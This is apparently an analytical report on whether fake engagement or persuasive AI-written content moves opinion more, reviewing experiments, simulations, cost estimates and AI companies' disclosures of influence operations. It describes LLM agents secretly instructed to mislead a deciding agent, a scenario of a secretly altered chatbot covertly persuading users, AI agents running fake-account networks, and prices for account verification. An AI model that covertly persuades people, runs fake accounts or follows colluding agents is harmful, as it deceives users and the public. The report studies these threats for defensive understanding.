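*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that answers a question after reading the opinions of five other agents. Some of the five had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. The researchers varied the number of these opponents, their capability, and the length and style of their arguments.

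Accuracy fell sharply as the number of opponents grew. On one set of questions that tests for gender stereotypes, GPT-4o was right 97 percent of the time with no opponents, 83 percent with three and 17 percent with five. The decline was similar for o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering.

Because Ko and colleagues varied the number and capability of opponents together, their data contain a real two-by-two comparison. With a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, answering difficult exam questions, the percentages of correct answers were:

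| | One opponent | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable opponents (Qwen2.5 7B) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| More capable opponents (Qwen2.5 14B) | 37.6 | 22.6 |

Going from one opponent to three lowered the model's score by an average of 11.9 percentage points, while making the opponents more capable lowered it by 4.3. The interaction was about 6 points, so adding opponents did more damage when they argued better. Capability mattered more than number when the same model had to choose the right software tool for a task. There, two extra opponents lowered its score by 5.3 points, and the same increase in capability lowered it by 7.1.

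The comparison between support and argument is imperfect. Each opponent gave a reason with its answer. Each also replaced an honest agent, so going from one opponent to three changed a four-to-one majority for the honest side into a three-to-two majority against it. Capability is also an imperfect measure of argument quality, especially when the conclusion is false.

Longer arguments also lowered accuracy. When a single opponent wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on stereotype questions whose text contained the answer. Adding a second opponent with a one-sentence argument lowered it by 16 to 18 points on the same kind of question. Appeals to expertise, logic or emotion lowered this model's accuracy by up to 7 points on some questions but had no effect on others, and they didn't increase opponents' influence over the smaller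 model.

A simpler explanation for these results than peer pressure is that the AI agents were partly following instructions. The instructions asked the deciding agent to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and some versions told it to combine everyone's views into one conclusion. An agent that trusts five other agents by default will fail badly when they are lying. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be harder to mislead.

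### Upvotes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style network where only AI agents can post and vote, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents there during the network's first month. For each agent with an upvoted post, the researchers calculated the share of its posts that came after its most popular one. The share was about 60 percent for the agents with the most "karma", a running total of approval, and about 35 percent for agents in the middle of the karma ranking. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents, especially popular ones, post more after receiving upvotes.

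The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Suppose that upvotes have no effect and that an agent's most popular post is equally likely to be any of its n posts. The expected share of posts that come after it is then

(n − 1) / (2n)

This is 33 percent for an agent with three posts and almost 50 percent for one with a hundred. If agents with more karma also post more, part of the decline from 60 to 35 percent would appear even if agents didn't react to upvotes. The 60 percent is still higher than chance alone would produce, but the most popular posts may come early for some other reason. More than half of all the posts in the data also belonged to a token-trading scheme, most of them from a single day, so a burst of automated posting could have added to the count. Testing whether upvotes cause agents to post would require assigning upvotes at random, as Oda and colleagues did with awards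 on Reddit. Even if upvotes did lead to more posts, that would not show that the agents' beliefs had changed.

### What AI audiences can stand in for

AI audiences matter in their own right because people increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. An agent that reads reviews before buying something, or summarises a public consultation for a council, could be misled by fabricated engagement that no human sees. An experiment on AI agents tests this threat directly, provided it uses the models and instructions that people deploy.

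AI agents are much less useful as substitutes for human readers. They don't have to worry about offending neighbours, and agents running on the same model share its errors. Results also vary between models. In Usman and Williamson's test, one of the larger models shifted its position reliably less when four accounts delivered the message. In *MoltNet*, agents differed from human users in several ways, including leaving nearly two thirds of posts without comments and seldom answering hostile remarks.

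Agents may also return to the positions their training favours. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations in which one or two agents tried to persuade the rest of a network. When two persuaders argued for opposite sides, the other agents tended to finish close to the position the underlying model favoured before the discussion began. Seeing a persuader's own posts predicted changes of position more strongly than seeing other agents pass the message on. If people behaved the same way, this would be some evidence that the message matters more than its apparent supporters. However, these are associations within a simulation, and they don't establish that people would behave this way.

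### How many people the experiment needs

None of this work crosses AI-written arguments with fabricated votes and measures what human readers privately believe. The reason may partly be size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups at the usual 5 percent threshold, researchers need roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

people in each group, where s is the standard deviation of their answers. With s at 25 points and d at 2, this gives 2,450. In the crossed design, the numbers depend on which 2-point difference the researchers want to detect:

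| Difference of 2 points | People per version | Total for four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of argument or of support | 1,225 | 4,900 |
| Gap between the two main effects | 2,450 | 9,800 |
| Interaction | 4,900 | 19,600 |

Detecting a main effect takes the fewest people because each side of the comparison combines two versions. The interaction needs twice as many people per version as the gap because it depends on the random error in all four averages. Larger differences need far fewer people, so the 4-point interaction in the high street example would need only a quarter as many, 1,225 per version.

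Measuring belief beforehand reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation in people's final answers comes from what they already believed. If the earlier and later answers correlate at r, adjusting for the earlier one multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the interaction requires about 7,100 people instead of 19,600.

Asking for a rating immediately before the message could bias the ranking. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed less after privately noting their own answer, and giving a rating might similarly weaken the crowd's effect more than the argument's. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking about the high street a week earlier, among questions on other subjects.

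These samples are large but feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people for their British experiments. Realistic software is also available. *VIRENA* (Hoes, Klüser and Gilardi, 2026) describes a research platform that imitates Instagram, Facebook, Reddit, X, WhatsApp and Messenger. Researchers can set the number of likes or votes on a post, add scripted replies or AI accounts, and randomly assign participants to conditions. The software records what each person saw and how long they looked at it, which would help identify people who never noticed the votes.

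VIRENA can also put several real people in the same discussion, as Magpie Social did. That makes the setting more natural, but participants who influence one another are no longer fully independent, a problem that individual sessions avoid. By the formula used earlier for related neighbours, ten people in one session whose answers have a correlation of 0.05 provide about as much information as seven independent participants.

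Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Limits*, instead alter real Reddit pages with a browser extension. It replaces the posts, comments and vote counts a participant sees, and stops the participant's own votes and comments from reaching the site. Nobody outside the study sees the fake material, unlike in the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView. In a test with 219 people, altered pages seemed about as realistic as untouched ones, even to participants who had been warned that pages might be changed. The test could have missed a modest difference, and it covered only two posts from a humour forum. The extension also works only with the old desktop version of Reddit.

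Researchers could run the high street experiment with either tool and almost no new engineering. Mao and colleagues have already used theirs to study vaccine posts, crossing the framing of the post with the framing and stance of the comments while holding vote counts constant.

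## From one reader to a whole campaign: reach, ranking and cost

An experiment on the high street thread would show how far votes and arguments move a reader who sees them. An operator needs the total for a whole campaign, which is the product of four quantities:

total shift = people reached × share who pay attention × shift per attentive exposure × share that lasts

Suppose one operator gets 10,000 voters to talk with a persuasive chatbot, while another puts fake upvotes in front of 5 million people. Few people notice the upvotes, and those who do hardly move. With these invented numbers, the two campaigns come out level:

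| | Conversations | Fake upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Share who pay attention | 100 percent | 10 percent |
| Shift per attentive exposure | 10 points | 0.2 points |
| Total shift before any fading | 100,000 points | 100,000 points |

Because the quantities multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total. What decides the answer in practice is how widely each could plausibly vary. The next table changes one quantity at a time for the upvote campaign:

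| Quantity changed | Range | Total shift from upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 500,000 to 50 million | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Share who notice | 2 to 30 percent | 20,000 to 300,000 |
| Shift per attentive exposure | 0 to 1 point | 0 to 500,000 |
| Share that lasts, relative to conversations | 25 to 100 percent | 25,000 to 100,000 |

Reach has the widest range above zero, but an operator can estimate it. The shift per exposure is harder to estimate and may be zero, in which case no amount of reach would help. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a shift of 0.2 points would take about 245,000 people in each group, all of whom had noticed the upvotes. The Covid experiments were far too small for that, so their null result doesn't rule out the effect this campaign needs. No experiment so far can show which of these two campaigns would be more effective.

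Most persuasion experiments find that conversations produce a shift of between 5 and 15 points. The reach of such conversations is much less certain, because the number of voters willing to talk politics with an unfamiliar chatbot could be anywhere from a few hundred to several million.

Reach is also easy to overstate. Platforms usually count impressions, and 5 million impressions may come from half a million people who each saw ten posts. If the tenth upvoted post influences a reader less than the first, the formula overestimates the total effect.

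### Votes as distribution

So far, this report has compared the effect of the upvotes with that of the arguments. On a platform that ranks posts by engagement, the upvotes can also increase the number of people who see the arguments.

Suppose 2,000 people would normally see a comment on the high street plan, and half of them would read it. A strong argument moves each reader by 6 points and a weak one by 0.5. Fake upvotes then lift the comment up the page, so that three times as many people see it:

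| Total shift | No fake upvotes | Fake upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak argument | 500 points | 1,500 points |
| Strong argument | 6,000 points | 18,000 points |

The same upvotes add 1,000 points when they promote the weak argument and 12,000 when they promote the strong one. If the upvotes themselves also moved each of the 3,000 readers by 0.2 points, that would add only 600. Fabricated engagement here works mostly by distributing persuasive content.

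It makes little sense to divide the 18,000 points between the two channels, because each depends on the other. The campaign would lose two thirds of its effect without the upvotes, and 92 percent with the weak argument in place of the strong one, which adds up to far more than 100 percent. A 10 percent larger audience and a 10 percent more persuasive argument are worth the same to the operator, so the cheaper one is the better next purchase.

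All of this assumes that fake votes raise a post's rank. Glenski and Weninger's Reddit experiment partly supports this: a single fake upvote raised the average final score of posts but did not reliably help comments. A platform that ignores votes from suspicious accounts could cut the multiplier from three to one, leaving only the small direct effect.

### Simulated feeds

Filippo Menczer's group at Indiana University has used simulations to compare ways of getting bad content into people's feeds. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) models about 10,000 accounts with follower links taken from Twitter. Each simulated user has a short feed and either posts something new or reshares an item from that feed. Users are more likely to reshare items that are appealing, recent, and popular among the accounts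 they follow.

The researchers then added fake accounts whose posts had a quality of zero, and measured the average quality of what real users saw, compared with a network that had no fake accounts:

| Tactic | Strongest setting | Remaining quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration (real users follow fake accounts) | A 10 percent chance of following each fake account | Less than half |
| Flooding (fake accounts' content gets extra exposure) | 32 times the exposure of real users' content | Less than 70 percent |
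| Deception (fake accounts post highly appealing content) | Maximum appeal for every post | About 70 percent |
| All three together | As above | 30 percent |

Infiltration did the most damage, but it is a way of building an audience, which helps an operator with either fabricated engagement or persuasive content. The result therefore doesn't show that fabricated engagement beats persuasive content. Flooding is the closest match to fabricated engagement, because Truong and colleagues count inflated popularity figures among the ways to achieve it. Deception is the closest match to persuasive content, although "appeal" in the model means only that people want to share a post. Flooding and deception did about equal harm.

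The strongest settings aren't comparable in strength, either. In a network with 100 fake accounts, if real users have a 10 percent chance of following each one, they follow ten of them on average, which is more than most real operators could hope for.

The simulation also measures exposure rather than belief. Fake accounts' posts have zero quality in it, so the remaining quality is roughly the share of the feed that still comes from real users. The simulation therefore helps estimate the number of people reached, but not the other three quantities in the formula.

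It does suggest that reach has diminishing returns. The number of users who saw a fake account's post grew roughly as the number of reshares to the power of 0.8. Ten times as many reshares would then bring roughly 6.3 times as many viewers (10^0.8), perhaps because many of the new resharers share followers. Targeting influential users also did less harm than spreading the effort widely. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), which used an earlier version of the model, traced this to the limited size of feeds. Once the most-followed users' feeds are full of bad content, adding more makes little difference, while many ordinary users see hardly any.

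Lou and colleagues also looked at real Twitter data. The more often likely bots tweeted an article from a low-credibility source, the more often people tweeted it too, and human tweets rose more than proportionally. Articles from fact-checkers did not show this pattern. This is consistent with bots drawing people's attention to low-credibility articles, but bots may also tweet articles that people are already sharing.

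Other simulations use language models instead of simple rules to represent people. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, put one AI agent with a fixed position among 50 simulated people. The share of simulated people who ended up on its side was 10.4 percent when none of them could see its posts, 23.4 percent when half could, and 42.9 percent when all could. In a separate test with 200 simulated people debating abortion, 80 agents raised support for their side by 12.5 percentage points. One highly visible account seems to have shifted opinion at least as much as the 80 agents did, though the comparison is loose because the populations differ. As with other AI audiences, the results may not carry over to real people.

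### Real readers and real rankings

Experiments with people also suggest that ranking can influence beliefs, though the evidence is less dramatic than some summaries of it. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, first had 497 Americans vote on short posts about six topics, with 12 posts on each. They then showed 995 other people three posts per topic, and asked for their beliefs before and after. Five rules determined which posts people saw:

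- random choice
- the most votes of any kind, up or down
- the most upvotes from people with the reader's own politics (personalised engagement ranking)
- the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes
- the most upvotes from the other side combined with indifference from the reader's own side, as a way to surface inconvenient facts

People who saw the posts their own side had upvoted found them the most insightful, but ended up with the least consensus and the least accurate beliefs. The problem in this experiment was ranking by the approval of like-minded people. Ranking by total votes did well on accuracy, beating the rule designed to improve accuracy in 83 percent of comparisons between groups. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, a July 2026 account of the experiment, presents the problem more broadly as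 one with engagement-based ranking.

Even that finding is weakly supported. Burton and colleagues measured accuracy with only three forecasts, including whether the American stock market would fall, so a ranking rule could do well because popular posts happened to back the right outcome. They also compared averages for groups of 100 people drawn repeatedly from the roughly 200 who saw each kind of feed. Group averages vary much less than individuals do, so small differences look large when measured in standard deviations of those averages. The rule designed to improve individual accuracy beat personalised engagement ranking on that measure by 0.82 of these standard deviations. By a rough calculation that treats the three forecasts alike, this is about 0.06 standard deviations between individuals, which could easily be chance.

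Every vote in this experiment was real. An operator who wanted to exploit personalised ranking would need fake accounts that looked like members of the target's own side. Creating them is harder than buying anonymous upvotes, but well within the abilities of a language model.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policies and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). It did not detectably change which party people identified with. This is the effect of an entire ranking system over seven weeks, so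 an operator who boosts a few posts would presumably have much less influence.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A likely reason, Gauthier and colleagues found, is that the algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after going back to the chronological feed. This may also explain why an earlier study that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

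The same thing could happen with fabricated engagement. A burst of fake upvotes may lift a post for only a few hours, but anyone who follows the account then will keep seeing its posts without the operator buying more engagement. Infiltration in Menczer's simulations and persistent follows on X both suggest that real followers are the most valuable thing an operator can get from fake accounts.

### What a persuaded voter costs

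Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuasion including the cost of getting people's attention. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Facebook's parent company Meta, with and without a $1 reward, and priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of one exposure divided by its lasting effect:

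| Method | Cost per exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta ad without a reward | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The paper later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* with nearly the same range, $48 to $75 (Hedrih, 2026, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*). A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who supports the policy, which is much less than a changed vote.

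The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how well the video's effect would carry over from a survey to a real advertisement, and used the lowest answer, 1 percent. They applied no such discount to the chatbot. The median expert said 14 percent, which would make the ad's lasting effect 0.7 points and its cost

$0.05 / 0.007 ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

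The chatbot would then cost about seven to ten times as much as the ad. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions differ, and that people on Prolific engaged with the chatbot more than people who came from Meta. But newer chatbots are more persuasive. In the 2026 tests, they raised support for the same policy by 20 points instead of 13. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the chatbot's cost would fall to about $31 to $48, still well above the ad's $7.

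Scale is the harder problem. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad with the reward, only 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, getting the 10,000 conversations in the break-even example would mean showing the ad to about 1.1 million people. Showing it to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000, while a month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million viewers and persuade about 21,000. Per 10,000 people shown an ad, the two methods persuade nearly the same number of voters, 4.4 with the chatbot and 5 with YouTube. Chen and colleagues still conclude that traditional methods are easier to scale. With the median expert's discount, the video would persuade about 70 per 10,000.

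### What a fake crowd costs

Nobody has made the same calculation for fabricated engagement, but part of the bill is public. A platform usually sends a new user a code by text message to check that a real person is signing up, and vendors with large stocks of SIM cards sell access to those codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices per verification for the year to July 2025:

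| Country | Price | Platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

At the British price, verifying the forty accounts in the high street thread would cost about $4. The actual cost would be higher because some purchases fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. If an operator pays 10 cents per attempt and 21 percent succeed, each verified account costs about 48 cents.

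Demand seems to affect some of these prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. On both apps, other users can see the country of an account's phone number. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no link with elections. An operator can register a Facebook or Instagram account wherever verification is cheap, so Japan's high prices protect Japanese readers on those platforms less than the table suggests.

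Ready-made fake comments are also cheap, at just over ten dollars for about 200. In the break-even example, if each conversation costs $2.64 and moves someone by 10 points, the chatbot operator pays about 26 cents per point. To match that, ten dollars' worth of comments has to move readers by a total of about 40 points. If each person who notices the comments moves by 0.2 points, 200 people would have to notice them. About 2,000 would have to see them if one in ten notices.

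A popular post easily reaches that many people. But if the effect per person were 0.002 points instead of 0.2, the comments would need an audience of 200,000. A fake crowd is affordable at these prices, but whether it is good value depends on the effect per person, which experiments have been too small to measure.

### What AI makes cheaper

AI has made persuasive content almost free, but getting people's attention still costs money. In Chen and colleagues' study, running the AI model cost about 5 cents per conversation, less than 2 percent of the total on Meta, so making the model free would hardly change the cost per persuaded voter. A more persuasive model would reduce that cost, as would a cheaper way of getting people to talk to it.

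The main exception is whoever controls a chatbot that people already use. The same study cites an estimate of 121 million daily users for the leading chatbots in March 2025. A developer, or someone who had secretly altered a developer's model, would pay nothing to reach its users. The eight-week study of covert persuasion suggests a small effect of about 1 percentage point on a hypothetical ballot. If that estimate held for 10 million users, it would still mean 100,000 people persuaded, nearly twice the number Chen and colleagues projected for advertising a chatbot to half of American adults.

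For fabricated engagement, AI saves less money on votes and likes, which a simple script can produce, than on comments and the upkeep of believable accounts, which once needed paid staff. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms with thousands of personas that learn from feedback. Each persona still needs an account, and language models don't lower the cost of the most reliable verifications, which come from physical SIM cards in large banks of phones.

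They may make each account last longer, which comes to much the same thing:

cost per real view = price of an account / (real views per day × days before removal)

Suppose an account costs 30 cents and 50 real people see its posts each day. If the platform removes it after three days, a thousand views cost $2, close to the lower end of the $2.70 to $8.10 that Google's figures imply for YouTube ads. If the account lasts 60 days, a thousand views cost 10 cents. Believable behaviour that keeps accounts from being removed could therefore save an operator more than cheap text does, and faster detection raises the price of a campaign without anyone having to judge whether its arguments are true.

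Late detection may also fail to undo the effect. When He and colleagues removed their 80 agents from the simulated abortion debate after 10 of its 50 rounds, support for the agents' position finished only 1 percentage point higher than without them. By round 30, the simulated people were repeating the position to one another. When the agents were removed then, support finished 5.5 points higher, about as high as if they had stayed.

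## What real campaigns used and what they achieved

In theory, a campaign of fake votes can be more or less effective than a campaign of arguments, depending on how many people each one reaches and how much it influences them. Studying real operations could show which is usually more effective, but investigators usually see only part of what an operation did.

Evidence about real campaigns comes at four levels, and most investigators measure only the first two. The first is activity, which is what the operators produced, such as the number of comments they posted. The second is engagement, which is how other users responded, and it matters only if those users are real. The third is exposure, which is how many people saw the material, and usually only the platform knows this. The fourth is belief change, which researchers can measure only by asking people what they think.

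AI companies often summarise their findings with the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 material stays within one community on one platform, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Category 2 usually means the material appeared on several platforms but real users hardly picked it up. Category 4 material has reached mainstream media, and the top two categories require amplification by prominent people or a political response.

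This scale measures how far material spreads, so it is a poor way to compare the two channels. A planted newspaper article counts as Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it, but fake likes can't earn that rating themselves because they can't appear in a newspaper. If forty fake likes bring a post to a journalist's attention, the post gets the rating and the scale doesn't record what the likes contributed.

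High engagement can be misleading because operators may generate it themselves. In the Chinese operation "Sneer Review", two TikTok videos had a combined 25,000 likes, and the main account's tweets typically had about 10,000 views each. The network had written many of the comments under these posts, so OpenAI warned that the likes and views might be fake too.

Low engagement can also make comments look less effective than they are. The marketing company behind "High Five" posted thousands of comments about Philippine politics, and OpenAI found none with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. An article with so little engagement would have failed, because articles spread when people share them. But someone can see forty comments praising the president and conclude that he is popular without responding to any of them. To find out whether the comments worked, investigators would need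 to know how many people saw them and what those people then believed about public opinion.

### Who sees fake accounts

Before the 2016 American election, staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter. For a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Eady and colleagues surveyed American Twitter users more than once and linked their answers to their feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw the most. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

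*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's records of which posts appeared on users' screens. These are more direct evidence of exposure than the data in Twitter studies that had to infer who had seen the tweets. The paper covered 49 networks that hid who was behind them, of which 13 had political or other strategic goals and 36 used politics to make money. Over nearly eight months around the 2020 election, these networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15 percent of active users, and 3 million on Instagram.

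Most of these people saw very little. The most exposed 1 percent of Facebook users accounted for 55 percent of the 175 million views, or about 38 views each. The other 34 million viewers averaged 2.3 views. A post counted as viewed after a quarter of a second on screen. Among survey participants who saw any of this content in the 41 days before the election, it averaged 0.3 percent of the political content they saw on Facebook.

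Three networks reached nearly 80 percent of the Facebook viewers. The largest, run by the American marketing firm Rally Forge, reached 1.3 million people directly and 13 million through reshares by users outside the network. A group in Kosovo reached about 10 million with a compromised comedy page and six fake accounts. The number of fake accounts seems to have mattered much less than getting real people to share posts or taking over an existing audience.

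People reshared the posts, but this doesn't show that persuasive content mattered more than fabricated engagement. Appel and colleagues did not count comments by the networks' own accounts, a tactic Rally Forge commonly used, so they can't say whether fake approval encouraged real users to share. A reshare also doesn't show that a post persuaded anyone. Only about 6 percent of Facebook viewers reshared anything, and they may have agreed with the posts already.

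For two of the moneymaking networks, Appel and colleagues also compared the beliefs of survey participants who had and hadn't seen the networks' posts. Those who had were worse at telling true information from false, but most of this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for earlier characteristics such as political ideology, apparently because the networks had reached people who were already different. The researchers warn that this result doesn't show whether the posts influenced people, because other differences between the groups could be hiding or imitating an effect.

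### What finding no effect can rule out

Suppose a survey includes 1,000 people who saw an operation's posts and many more who did not, and that voters are evenly split between two candidates. Even if the two groups were otherwise alike, the margin of error on the difference between their votes would be about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

This survey would easily detect a shift of 13 percentage points, which is how much a chatbot conversation raised support for lower college fees. It would probably miss a shift of half a point, which among 37 million people would be 185,000 votes. If the adjustments for earlier differences worked, finding no effect is therefore good evidence against a large effect on the average person who saw the posts. There could still have been a small effect on many people, or a large one on the few who saw most of the material.

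These studies also provide little evidence about the effects of apparent consensus. A fake crowd could leave a person's own view unchanged but persuade them that most of their neighbours disagree, which might be enough to keep them quiet. Appel and colleagues list the effect on general public perceptions as a question for future research. Both studies also cover elections held before language models could run convincing accounts.

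### AI-written comments and planted articles

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described five campaigns, none of which scored above Category 2. Some operators used AI to make their posts look popular. According to an NPR story carried by LAist, they received little real engagement, and some of it came from users calling the posts fake.

Real commenters often outnumbered the fake ones. OpenAI found that comments from the "Bad Grammar" network were typically a minority of the replies to any one post. It also found that unrelated users usually wrote more replies than the "Corrupt Comment" network, whose accounts replied to associates of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In Asch's experiments, a majority lost most of its influence when a single partner answered truthfully, so a fake crowd surrounded by real disagreement probably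 does little to create an appearance of consensus.

Fake popularity did not reliably attract real interest. Some accounts in an operation called "Uncle Spam" had thousands of followers. OpenAI could not tell whether those followers were genuine, but the accounts' posts got few likes or reposts.

A commercial service that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 gave AI more control over engagement, using Claude to decide when its accounts would like, comment on or share other people's posts. Anthropic reported that the accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but that none of their content went viral. The service seems to have aimed at lasting relationships with users, so the lack of viral posts doesn't show that it failed. Nobody measured whether the people it contacted changed their views. Later that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic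 had exposed, apparently this one, to an actor that OpenAI had banned in 2024, so operators banned by one company may simply switch to another company's model.

One campaign from this period used both channels. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably originating in China, that used ChatGPT to write short English comments attacking a Chinese dissident and long Spanish articles criticising the United States. The comments drew minimal engagement on X. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles, which OpenAI rated Category 4.

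The articles almost certainly had more potential readers, but OpenAI based its rating on the sites' wide readership and could not determine how many people read the articles. The operators also seem to have paid to place some of them, and at least one site labelled an article as sponsored. The articles' success may therefore owe as much to paid placement as to good writing.

### Nine cases from Anthropic

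Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence cases that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rated eight of them:

| Operation, as Anthropic describes it | Main methods | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Slanted news on a local radio station | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned campaigns | Propaganda presented as independent opinion | 3 |
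| Campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates | Fake influencer accounts, ghost-written testimony | 3 |
| Fake news aimed at rural Bangladesh | Videos of invented news stories | 3 |
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, promoted by fake accounts | 2 |
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts, inflated view counts, a fake news site | 2 |
| Campaign linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, private conversations, coordinated accounts | 2 |
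| Political posts in Kenya | Posts written to look like grassroots opinion | 1 |

The Kenyan and Malaysian operations relied most heavily on fabricated engagement, and both received low ratings. But the French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and did no better than the Malaysian platform. A large supply of content meant to persuade achieved little without readers. The highest-rated operation had a radio station with an existing audience. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, and little or no genuine engagement with most of the rest.

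But not every item from state media reached a large audience. In the ninth case, which Anthropic did not rate, people working for Russian state outlets used Claude to help write news. One Telegram post that investigators matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views, although other material aired.

The Malaysian platform sold inflated engagement figures as part of its service. Its own records listed millions of likes and views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these numbers. Even if accurate, they would show only that the platform had delivered fake engagement.

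The campaign linked to the Iranian opposition group most resembles the conversations in persuasion experiments. Its operators had Claude imitate a real activist and discuss politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. People may trust an activist they know far more than an unfamiliar chatbot, so the experiments could understate the effect of such conversations. Anthropic has no evidence about what the contacts came to believe. The Breakout Scale is especially unhelpful here because a private conversation could change someone's mind completely without spreading.

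Some of the material in the campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates was meant for a very small audience. The operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Fake likes would have done little to influence diplomats in a meeting. Anthropic could not confirm that any of this material reached its intended audience.

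### Agents running the accounts

The same month, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to run networks of fake accounts. American officials told the reporters that agents had handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. The reporters described the campaigns as crude and as an early sign of what might follow.

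The clearest information about results concerns IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, but Sellek said they were not very successful. They also published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election.

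IntelEye says it was doing defensive research and does not run influence campaigns, so Sellek had a reason to play down the results. If his figures are right, each working account cost ten times the purchase price.

These reports are good evidence that agents can run fake accounts. They give no comparable figures for the Iranian and Chinese campaigns, and nobody has published data on how many real people saw any of the three countries' posts or changed their minds afterwards.

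### The same operators, two channels

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes another operation that tried both channels. Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then offered them to editors under seven invented names. They placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets. One of the names was Ervin B. Hoskins, whose column warning Americans about the war appeared in a small Florida newspaper (Mina, 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*).

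The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). "Sponsored Discontent" showed the same pattern. Comparing two methods used by one operator is fairer than comparing different operators, because skill, resources and political aims vary less.

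Even so, the comparison falls far short of a crossed experiment. The articles were longer than the comments, appeared in different places and probably had different readers. They also carried a social signal, since readers may assume that an independent editor considered an accepted article worth publishing. But one of the outlets was a community section of Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

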